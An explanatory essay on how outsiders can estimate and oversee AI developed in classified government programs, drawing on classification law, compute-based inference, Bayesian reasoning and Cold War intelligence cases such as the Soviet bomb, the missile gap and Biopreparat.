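# Forecasting and Overseeing AI Developed in Classified Programs

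## What classification hides and from whom

A classified program is government work whose details, and sometimes existence, the law restricts to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their jobs. Governments have long built bombers, spy satellites and codebreaking machines this way, and they can do the same with artificial intelligence (AI). An agency can train a model, modify a commercial one, test it or use it, and keep any of that secret from the public, other governments and most legislators.

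Everyone outside a hidden AI program is therefore left asking what it can do and who can check it. They have to estimate what it can do from indirect evidence, and they can miss a real program or infer one that does not exist. Checking a program requires access, which even officials with the highest clearances often lack.

### Levels, clearances and special access

In the United States, presidents have set most classification rules by executive order since 1940. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) traces this authority chiefly to the president's constitutional role, though its extent is disputed. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels according to the harm a leak could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official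 who classifies information must be able to identify or describe that harm. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence methods, cryptology and scientific or technological matters related to national security. The government must own the information, control it or have had it produced. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment.

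Classification is looser in practice. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a military notice to industry, according to which hundreds of officials can classify information and their outdated tools lead to problems including high error rates and frequent over-classification. A secret marking is therefore weak evidence that the information is important.

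A clearance alone does not give a person access to classified information. Under the order, they must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that someone in the executive branch has decided that they need that particular information for a lawful government task. A Top Secret clearance does not entitle an engineer who works on submarine sonar to see an AI project down the corridor.

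The government can further protect its most sensitive work with a special access program, whose access rules are stricter than the work's classification level alone requires. (The intelligence agencies call their equivalent a controlled access program.) The government may create a special access program only if the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary rules are not enough, or if a statute requires it. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) restricts entry to the minimum number of people necessary. As the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) explains, a program is "acknowledged" if the government admits it exists and "unacknowledged" if its existence is secret. A few unacknowledged programs are also "waived", which under the governing statute means that the Pentagon reports on them to Congress by a narrower route. Under a companion Department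 of Defense instruction, waived programs remain subject to congressional oversight.

Britain classifies all government information, while the American system leaves ordinary paperwork unclassified. The UK government's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read* sets out three tiers, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, with most public sector information in OFFICIAL. Both countries limit access to people with a need to know, and this limit matters most to anyone seeking information from outside.

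### Three kinds of outsider

An outsider here is anyone who estimates or oversees a program without full access to it. The largest group is the uncleared public, including journalists, academics and most AI researchers. They can read published budgets, contract notices, building permits, job advertisements and company statements, and buy commercial satellite images. None of these sources shows a secret program directly, but together they can reveal information about one. The Obama administration's classification order accounts for this by letting officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal something that none reveals alone.

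A rival state can see all of that and more. It has national technical means, which are satellites, signals interception and other remote collection that need no consent from the country observed, and it has spies and hackers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's in-house journal, argues that human sources inside a program will become more valuable because AI will make technical collection cheap while flooding the world with noise and disinformation. A foreign service with a well-placed agent can know more about an American program than most members of Congress do.

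Those members belong to the third group, cleared overseers who have not been let into the program. A U.S. Air Force (2017) policy gives members of the defense and intelligence committees access to special access programs within their committee's remit. For a waived program, however, only the chair, the senior minority member and the staff directors have access, unless the secretary or deputy secretary of defense approves more people. Other members of the same committee have the same general right to see classified material, but they vote on the defense budget without knowing what that program is. Unlike journalists and foreign analysts, they sit on a committee whose questions officials must answer, but they have trouble knowing what to ask.

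### Four things that can be secret

"Secret government AI" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

The government might build a model in secret. For example, a signals-intelligence agency could train one from scratch on intercepted communications in its own data center. If the agency classified everything from the design to the fact that training took place, outsiders would have nothing to examine.

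A government might also adapt a commercial model with secret data. Suppose an air force buys a copy of a model that anyone can rent and trains it further on years of radar recordings. The public can test the original, which gives a fair idea of the copy's general ability but not of what the recordings added. Companies already supply models for classified networks, so this arrangement requires much less than a secret laboratory would.

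When an agency uses an unmodified model, the only secret may be how the agency uses it. For example, an agency might have a well-known model read captured messages and propose targets, but keep secret the task, the instructions and the degree of human review. In other cases, the public knows the use but not which model is involved. Lawrence reported that the Pentagon will try out AI tools for deciding how to classify documents, and that the department did not immediately answer questions about which models the tools use.

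Finally, test results can be secret even when the model is sold publicly. If government testers find that a commercial model can break into a common type of power-grid controller, officials may classify the finding because vulnerabilities are one of the categories of information they can classify. This case matters in practice because, under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency designates certain models for their cyber capabilities.

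In all four, officials can classify information only if the government owns, controls or commissioned it. Under the 2009 order, they can classify what the government adds to a company's privately built model, does with it or learns about it, but they cannot classify the model merely because it is powerful.

### From inputs to capability

Satellites cannot photograph what a model can do, so outsiders have to infer it from the steps that produce the model. A developer spends money on chips, buildings, electricity and researchers. The researchers run the chips for weeks or months to train a model, and the developer tests it to learn what it can do. The early steps leave physical and financial traces, and later steps leave progressively fewer.

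*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews the methods a state can use without the other side's cooperation and gives at least one way to evade each.

| Input | What a watcher can look for | How a government can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Unusual purchases of specialized hardware | Shell companies |
| Chips | Surges in customs records | Local manufacture, older chips |
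| Buildings | Cooling equipment and heat in satellite images | Underground sites, heat pumped into a large body of water |
| Electricity | Heavy use in grid data | Masked consumption, a site inside a power plant |
| People | Insiders willing to talk | Strict secrecy, a small staff |

An observer who has measured a site's power supply can estimate how much training the site could have done. The total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP, is the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a 10-megawatt site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak. If training achieves 40% of that, the site performs 4 ×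 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. Wasil and colleagues give 10²⁵ FLOP as the approximate scale of the most powerful models of 2024, so a 10-megawatt site could have trained such a model in about a month.

These measurements show what the chips could have done that month, but the chips might instead have been answering users' queries or running a dozen smaller projects. Wasil and colleagues expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations. Inferring capability from computing is even less certain, because methods improve. A RAND report on the know-how behind AI systems finds that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months. At that pace, the same chips can do after two years what would earlier have taken eight times as many. An outsider who counts the chips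 correctly but guesses wrong about the methods can therefore be off by a factor of eight.

The chain also works much better for some of the four kinds of secret than for others. It works best for a large model that a government trains from scratch, where it can at least set an upper limit on what was possible. An agency that adapts a commercial model starts with one that someone else trained, often in public view, and may need only a small fraction of the chips. Secret uses can leave almost no physical trace, and secret test results leave none.

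### Weighing evidence, and its absence

Outsiders seldom get proof that a classified program exists, so they need a disciplined way to decide how much a clue should change their estimate. They start with a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the suspicion turned out to be true. They then adjust it using the clue's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if the program exists than if it does not.

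Suppose 10 in every 100 comparable situations conceal a program, and an agency's AI researchers abruptly stop publishing. If this happens in 60% of situations with a program and 20% of those without one, where people change jobs or a budget runs out, then an outsider would see it in 6 of the 10 situations with a program and 18 of the 90 without. A program therefore exists in 6 of the 24 situations where the outsider sees this clue, or 25%. The same result comes from multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by 3, because the clue is three times as likely if a program exists, which gives odds of 3 to 9. The clue raises the probability of a program from 10% to 25%, so the program still probably does not exist.

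A second, independent clue of the same strength would bring the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%. If both clues come from the same defector, the estimate stays near 25%.

The base rate is often the least reliable number in the calculation. Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), sorted 35 past American innovations into five groups and calculated the share of each that the government had led. The shares ranged from 23% for earlier AI developments to 78% for megaprojects. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the lower figure to 47% and the higher to 91%, so two careful people who agree about the evidence can reach very different estimates because they chose different precedents.

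The eleven forecasters and policy experts who saw these figures in a workshop gave, on average, a 34% chance that a government-led project would produce the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, if such a system arrives in the United States by 2035. Their average 90% range was 11% to 61%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney counted a project as government-led only if the government both decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model. A project can meet that definition without being classified, just as the Apollo program was government-led but public. A prior for a secret project therefore has to be lower than 34%, but there is no agreed way to estimate how much lower.

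Finding nothing is evidence too, but only to the extent that the search would have found something. With the same 10% prior and a search that never raises a false alarm, an empty result lowers the probability to about 1% if the search catches 90% of real programs, but only to 9.5% if it catches 5%.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that a classifier Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The smaller sites are harder to recognize because of how they are cooled. A 10-megawatt site needs large cooling towers that look out of place on a small building, while a 1-megawatt site can use the sort of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets. If this classifier finds nothing in an area, that is therefore strong evidence against a large, undisguised data center there,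 but almost no evidence against a small one.

"Undisguised" matters in that sentence because the hit rate for large sites, which comes from a single study, assumes that no one was trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined government might conceal a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult. A searcher needs the hit rate against an opponent who knows the search is coming, and that number is usually a guess. If finding a site would raise the probability of a program, then finding none must lower it, even if only slightly, so an empty scan should not be treated as a sign of skillful hiding and a reason for more suspicion.

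## American estimates of Soviet bombs and missiles, 1945 to 1961

The Cold War offers a test of this kind of reasoning, because the United States has declassified many of its forecasts of secret Soviet programs and historians now know how those programs turned out. American intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came. A decade later, when the Soviet missile buildup had barely begun, they expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps ten times as many intercontinental missiles as it had.

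### Forecasting the Soviet atomic bomb

The 1949 forecast came from the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee, which included the CIA, the State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission. In July the committee gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August. CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before President Harry Truman announced it (Burr 2009).

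Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the forecast to a single paragraph from October 1946, in which the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years, the office studied the question further and settled on 1953, which made the forecast worse.

American analysts could observe very little. The security police ran the Soviet nuclear sites, which were deep inside the country, and Soviet physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. So they based their estimates on what they knew about Soviet industry and science, the German scientists the Soviets had recruited or captured, and the American experience of building a bomb.

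American analysts started with uranium, because both kinds of bomb fuel, enriched uranium and plutonium, are made from it. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that could help process the ore.

The office then used the American timetable to estimate when the Soviets would have a bomb. In June 1947 it judged that they had at best a very small reactor, like the one that American physicists first ran in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months after that, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the office called the absolute lower limit. It expected the real date to be later because it thought export controls and poor ore would slow the work.

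The American timetable was nearly the right length, though Steury faults it as a guide. The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow in December 1946, and the first Soviet bomb test followed 32 months later. The analysts began their count about five months too late and then added years for obstacles that the Soviets overcame.

The largest of those supposed obstacles was a shortage of uranium ore. The estimates of Soviet ore came from prewar geological surveys, but by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. The analysts got a good indirect clue in December 1946, when a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, had begun making distilled calcium, which can separate uranium metal from its ore. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons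 a year.

Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist, recalled in the CIA's journal that his group set out to learn which ordinary German industries used calcium, and how much. According to Steury, no industry other than uranium production could have used so much calcium of such purity, and in July 1947 shipping papers showed three rail cars of it leaving for a Soviet uranium plant.

The analysts calculated from the amount of calcium that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and they inferred that two plutonium reactors were under construction. They then set that inference aside because the ore reserves known from an old survey could not support a project of that size. They trusted the survey over a well-placed source, even though wartime aerial photographs of the factory supported his production figures.

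By 1949 the agencies also had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water program. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material such as heavy water or graphite that slows neutrons enough to sustain the chain reaction. In a State Department note accompanying the July estimate, R. Gordon Arneson reasoned that if the Soviets used only heavy water, they could not make enough fuel before mid-1951. He reported that there were not even poor-quality rumors of reactor-grade graphite, though he would not rule it out. A graphite reactor in the southern Urals produced the plutonium for the first test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

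Arneson had one more clue, a newly completed chemical plant that looked designed to extract plutonium. Such a plant would normally suggest that the Soviets had plutonium to extract, or soon would. He allowed for that in the mid-1950 date, but he also suggested that they might have built the plant early, as the Americans had done during the war.

Some evidence did point to delay. A July 1948 memorandum to Truman, included in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, relayed a report that slow progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority in the summer of 1947. But a leader's impatience says little about how close a project is to success, because his schedule may be unrealistic.

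The analysts also misjudged espionage. Soviet agents had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program that officials hid even from most of Congress. Steury found that in July 1950, months after the arrest of the physicist Klaus Fuchs, the CIA still believed the Soviets had gained nothing from this. Burr estimates that espionage saved them a year or two. Accounting for that would have moved the forecast from mid-1953 to between mid-1951 and mid-1952, which was still about two to three years late.

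A RAND report described in Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* argued that the Soviets had taken surprisingly long to build a bomb, given how much their physicists already knew by 1945. The CIA's estimates office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 but devoted none of them to the Soviet bomb.

Scholars disagree about how much the organization of intelligence was to blame. The historian Houghton argues in *The Nuclear Spies* that central control of atomic intelligence produces better assessments. In a *Book Review Roundtable* on the book, Rovner instead blames the rising barriers that excluded scientists outside government, and Gallagher warns against marginalizing experts who raise awkward questions. If Rovner and Gallagher are right, American secrecy contributed to the errors in estimating the Soviet atomic program.

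### How air sampling caught the test

The United States did better at detecting the Soviet bomb than at forecasting it. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, assigned the air force to find physical traces of foreign nuclear work, and by the spring of 1949 an interim network was operating routinely. Burr recounts that on 3 September a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters that trapped airborne particles. Technicians checked the filters with a Geiger counter and found radioactivity.

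This was the system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, so an alert alone was weak evidence of a bomb. The Air Force sent up more flights and gave samples to two laboratories. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, found that most of the radioactivity came from products of nuclear fission that were probably no more than a month old. Navy researchers found debris in rainwater from Alaska and Washington, and British aircraft collected more near Scotland. Meteorologists traced the air masses back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. The debris also showed that the bomb used plutonium.

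On 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman a cautious report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific, according to the History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019). Truman's announcement of the Soviet test two weeks later probably stunned the Soviet leaders, who had not known that the United States had a system for detecting such tests. They had kept the test secret to avoid giving Washington a reason to speed up its own weapons work. The discovery helped prompt NSC 68, a 1950 government paper that called for massive military spending.

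Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October that the CIA had not been surprised, because its error was only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date the CIA had considered possible for a Soviet bomb. The chairman then read out the estimate that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. An agency that gives both dates can defend itself by citing whichever proves closer, unless it also attaches a probability to each.

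A nuclear test in the open air scatters debris that the testing country cannot contain and other countries can collect on air filters. Training an AI model releases nothing comparable, so forecasters of secret AI programs may never get such physical evidence to correct their estimates.

### When silence in the journals is evidence

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had drawn a better conclusion from much less evidence. In 1940 he had helped to discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger. In early 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, he looked through foreign physics journals for reactions to this work. He found none, and he noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared, along with the names of the physicists who used to write them. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Joseph Stalin to urge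 a Soviet project.

He was right, and his inference was sound as well as lucky. American physicists had published on fission at a great pace since its discovery, and the subject was plainly not exhausted, so a sudden stop needed an explanation. Some physicists had left for other war work, such as radar, but that did not easily explain why papers on the whole subject had stopped at once. The letter's effect on Soviet policy is harder to judge, because Soviet agents in London had already reported on British bomb research.

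American analysts faced a Soviet silence a few years later and could learn almost nothing from it. Soviet physicists had stopped openly discussing work related to atomic energy when the Second World War began, years before Stalin ordered an all-out effort in 1945, so analysts could not use the silence to date the start of that effort. By March 1948, according to Steury, CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the country. Soviet journals would have been just as empty whether a bomb was due in 1949 or in 1953, so the silence had a likelihood ratio of about one between the two dates.

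Silence is good evidence of a secret project when a group that had been publishing freely stops abruptly and has no ordinary reason to stop. If half of all comparable groups would go quiet anyway, silence can be at most twice as probable with a secret project as without one, because no probability exceeds 100%. AI companies already withhold methods from their competitors, so a researcher who stops publishing may have joined one. Flyorov's evidence was about as clear as such evidence gets, but he could infer from it only that a project probably existed, not how far the Americans had got.

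### The missile gap

After 1949 the agencies made the opposite error and overestimated Soviet strength. At an air display in 1955, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten heavy bombers around the reviewing stand in different formations. Western observers thought they saw at least 20, which implied that the Soviets had as many as 40. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, part of an official history, recounts that the agencies kept overstating Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957.

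In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, from the same test range. American analysts had expected the first usable Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. They revised this to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*.

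In December 1957 the agencies issued the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, a National Intelligence Estimate giving their joint judgment and any dissents. They expected up to ten prototypes at first, and thought the Soviets could probably have 100 ICBMs about a year later and 500 within two or three years. The following year's estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, repeated both figures but explained in a footnote that the agencies had picked them arbitrarily to measure Soviet capacity. The figures were a ceiling, like the one a count of AI chips gives, not a forecast of what the Soviets would build. The agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy the missile.

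By February 1960 the agencies had replaced the ceiling with a forecast. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), they concluded that the existing Soviet program would put 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. They acknowledged that this forecast depended on a judgment about Soviet goals, which they had based partly on calculations of how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases and missile sites.

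The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* re-examined the evidence that summer and could not identify any operational launch sites. Without direct evidence, it set out three illustrative programs that would reach 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. Army and Navy intelligence favored the smallest program, the CIA's director the middle one and Air Force intelligence the largest. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the corresponding figures for mid-1961 as 50, 150 and 200.

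In June 1961 the agencies lowered the joint figure to between 50 and 100. In September they cut it to between 10 and 25.

| Date of estimate | Main figure for ICBMs ready to launch in mid-1961 | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 possible | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | About 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 50 | 200 |
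| June 1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961 (outcome) | 10–25 | Accepted main figure | About 50 |

The February 1960 forecast was thus roughly 6 to 20 times too high. The September figure was also an estimate, but of Soviet strength at the time. Its low end covered the possibility that the Soviets had only a few launchers, at the test range and perhaps one other place.

The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) shows the disagreement most clearly, because each side had much the same evidence. The majority saw reasonably good evidence for two to four launch complexes but estimated that 10 to 15 existed. They based the higher number on what they called their sense of the program's tempo and on a judgment about how much they had probably missed.

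Army and Navy intelligence thought a large ICBM program would have been hard to miss. The missile weighed 450,000 to 500,000 pounds, about twice as much as the American Atlas, and it depended on railways, so its launch sites would be major construction projects. An intensive search had not found even a probable launch site. For other missiles, the Soviets had built a trial launch site at the test range before or while building the operational sites, but no trial site for the ICBM had appeared until 1960. The two services concluded that the Soviets had deployed few ICBMs or none, and that the near absence of evidence supported this conclusion.

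The Air Force's intelligence chief drew the opposite lesson. He argued that because Soviet secrecy was extreme and American coverage was partial, the agencies should expect to find only a small portion of what existed. He counted six areas with reasonably good evidence and about 20 more under study, and wrote that if some of those proved false, others would undoubtedly replace them. His point about secrecy and coverage was fair, but his claim about replacements meant that finding any particular suspected site empty would not count against the estimate.

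Satellite photographs settled most of the dispute. The United States had been developing CORONA, a series of satellites that photographed the ground and dropped the film back to earth in capsules. Gresham notes that the early ones were unreliable and that weather limited what they could photograph, but in August 1960 they began to return usable film. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where the Soviets were most likely to have put ICBMs. The declassified text of their September estimate, the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), still omits the lines that describe the new sources.

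The analysts had now identified five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in places that no one had suspected. Many of the other sites on their list were empty. The new evidence also supported their earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, though they had been wrong to think that these missiles were in mobile units.

Politicians had meanwhile used the high numbers. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed in November 1959 that one factory had produced more than 250 ICBMs in a year. *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* (Cabell, 1961), prepared for President John F. Kennedy and dated 6 September 1961, advised that Soviet propaganda had made the country's missile force seem stronger than it was. In the United States, Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, accused the Eisenhower administration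 of letting the Soviets get ahead, and Kennedy repeated the charge in his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower had reason to doubt the gap because photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown no large deployment, but he would not disclose the intelligence, so the best evidence against the frightening estimates in the newspapers stayed classified. In October 1961, a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, finally described in public how strong American nuclear forces were by comparison.

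### Why the missile numbers were too high

Mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an opponent will act as one's own side would, is a common but incomplete explanation for the errors in these estimates. The agencies did rely on American experience. The CIA (1955) acknowledged that it based its forecasts for several other kinds of missile mainly on assumed Soviet requirements and on the American missile program. But mirror-imaging does not show which way an estimate will err, since analysts also used an American timetable for the bomb and predicted it later than it arrived. It also does not explain the highest missile estimates, because the Air Force's intelligence chief thought that the Soviets, unlike the Americans, sought world domination and would want a decisive military advantage to achieve it.

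Worst-case reasoning played some part. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence director wanted the agencies to publish the largest force the Soviets could possibly have, which he put at 200 launchers, so that policymakers would know what they could not rule out. He thought the probable range was 75 to 125. Publishing a maximum is reasonable if readers don't mistake it for the forecast. The main forecast of February 1960, however, was not a worst case. The agencies had considered and rejected a Soviet crash program of 400 to 500 missiles, and their forecast was still far too high. In 1949, by contrast, Arneson had explained that the bomb estimate assumed fairly quick Soviet progress because military planners preferred to be safe, but the estimate still predicted the bomb later than it came.

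The dissents fit institutional interest better. The Air Force operated the American bombers and ICBMs, and a large Soviet force strengthened its case for more of them. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, and they gave the lowest figures. Yet the Army and Navy had expected about 140 missiles in February 1960, and the State Department, which did not buy missiles, gave a higher figure than the CIA in 1961. Rivalry can explain why some agencies gave higher figures than others, but not why all their early estimates were so far from the truth. The Army and Navy also had good reasons for their low figure, whatever their motives.

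The best explanation is that the agencies treated intended production as actual production. They knew that the Soviets could build hundreds of ICBMs and believed that Soviet leaders wanted them, so where they lacked evidence, they assumed a plausible construction schedule. Khrushchev's boasts made that schedule more believable, and every agency accepted some version of it. The agencies had much more evidence of actual deployment for medium-range missiles, and their estimates of those were close. American agencies later made an inference about Iraq's weapons similar to the one they had made about Soviet ICBMs.

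According to Cabell's memorandum, the Soviets could have deployed many more of their first ICBM, but they found it so cumbersome that they chose to field only a few and work on a better one. The schedule had not accounted for this choice, which no measurement of factories could have revealed. In September 1961, the agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers, and they forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963. This time, though, they based the forecast on the number of complexes under construction, and they expected to detect any major new building program.

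## Weapons programs hidden in civilian industry: the Soviet Union and Iraq

The missile gap closed once satellites photographed the suspected sites, because an intercontinental missile base is easy to recognize. Photographs help much less with dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and seeing the machine doesn't tell an outsider which. Western governments misjudged such programs in both directions. They greatly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons program and missed most of Iraq's work on uranium enrichment before 1991. Then, in 2002, American agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, which had actually ended in 1991.

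### A weapons program inside the drug industry

The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in November 1969, and Britain, which had already done so, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators then removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 outlawed developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but it left research legal and did not provide for inspectors.

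At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program, which dated from 1928. Until then the Ministry of Defense had done the work in its own laboratories. In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo created a second, nominally civilian organization, Biopreparat, to research and produce weapons behind a front of drug and biotechnology work. In *Nuclear blindness*, Davis (1999) counts 52 Biopreparat sites and estimates that civilian work was never much more than 15% of their activity. Some sites were workshops and garages, and others designed fermenters or built chambers for testing weapons.

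The cover worked well because a real biotechnology industry needs the same things as a biological weapons program. Biopreparat recruited through the academies of science and the health ministry, as a drug company might. Davis estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with another 15,000 in the military laboratories, and that it probably cost at least 1.5 billion rubles in its first 15 years. He considers that a large sum for biology but relatively modest next to the cost of nuclear weapons research, so it would have stood out less to an outsider who watched military budgets. Much of the program was standby capacity. Leitenberg describes at least seven or eight plants that together could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of being ordered to.

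While hiding their own biological weapons program, the Soviets wrongly suspected that the United States still had one. Davis writes that they did not believe the United States would be so foolish as to abandon its biological weapons. The FBI and the Army had encouraged this mistake by running a double agent who told the Soviets, even after November 1969, that the American program was secretly continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended that summer. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials that the operation did not influence the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He adds that Soviet intelligence never worked out where the supposed American program was.

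### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026), a Russian magazine reported in November that an explosion at a military facility had released deadly bacteria. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies thought spores had escaped from a military microbiology laboratory in the city, which would have suggested that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

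The official story was hard to refute because part of it was true. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city did die of it that spring. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented their data on 96 human cases in the United States, attributing 79 to eating infected meat and 17 to skin contact. Several American scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the explanation plausible but wanted more evidence.

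Both explanations predicted sick animals and people, but they differed on where the victims would have been. Contaminated meat would have infected people wherever it was sold, while a cloud of spores would have infected those downwind. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues visited the city twice to check which pattern the cases fit, as described in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994).

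The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team rebuilt the case list from other sources. The most important was a Russian government list of 68 people who had died, drawn up to compensate their families. The researchers compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their families. The final list had 77 patients, 11 of whom had survived.

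They knew both the home and workplace of 66 of these patients, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometers long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city, though three of the 60 lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Six villages where animals had died lay along the same line, the farthest 50 kilometers from the laboratory.

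The team dated the release using five victims who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes there, starting on Monday, 2 April. Records from the city's airport show that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but in fewer than 2% of the observations for the rest of April. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later. Tainted meat would not explain why the victims lined up with that Monday's wind, so this pattern is very strong evidence for an airborne leak.

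The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak is much weaker evidence of a large weapons program than of a leak from the laboratory. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. Officers at the laboratory said they had been working on an improved vaccine, which the treaty allowed, and an accident with so little material could have happened in a vaccine laboratory. The team proved where the spores came from and that the official explanation was false, but did not determine what the laboratory had been doing. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who now calls himself Ken Alibek, later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

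### What Pasechnik revealed

Western governments had suspected the Soviets for years, but few people were working on the question. The Spectator (1993) recalled that the CIA blamed the outbreak on weapons research. Davis writes that after the treaty, governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let their specialists retire or move to other work. Even in 1979, a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous". Davis blames a habit of judging weapons by the size of their explosion, which led governments to focus mainly on nuclear missiles.

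In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, he described a network of secret laboratories that posed as a commercial organization and studied anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) adds that the work included new, genetically engineered pathogens. American and British intelligence had been right that the Soviets were cheating, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik showed that the program was ten times larger than the agencies had estimated.

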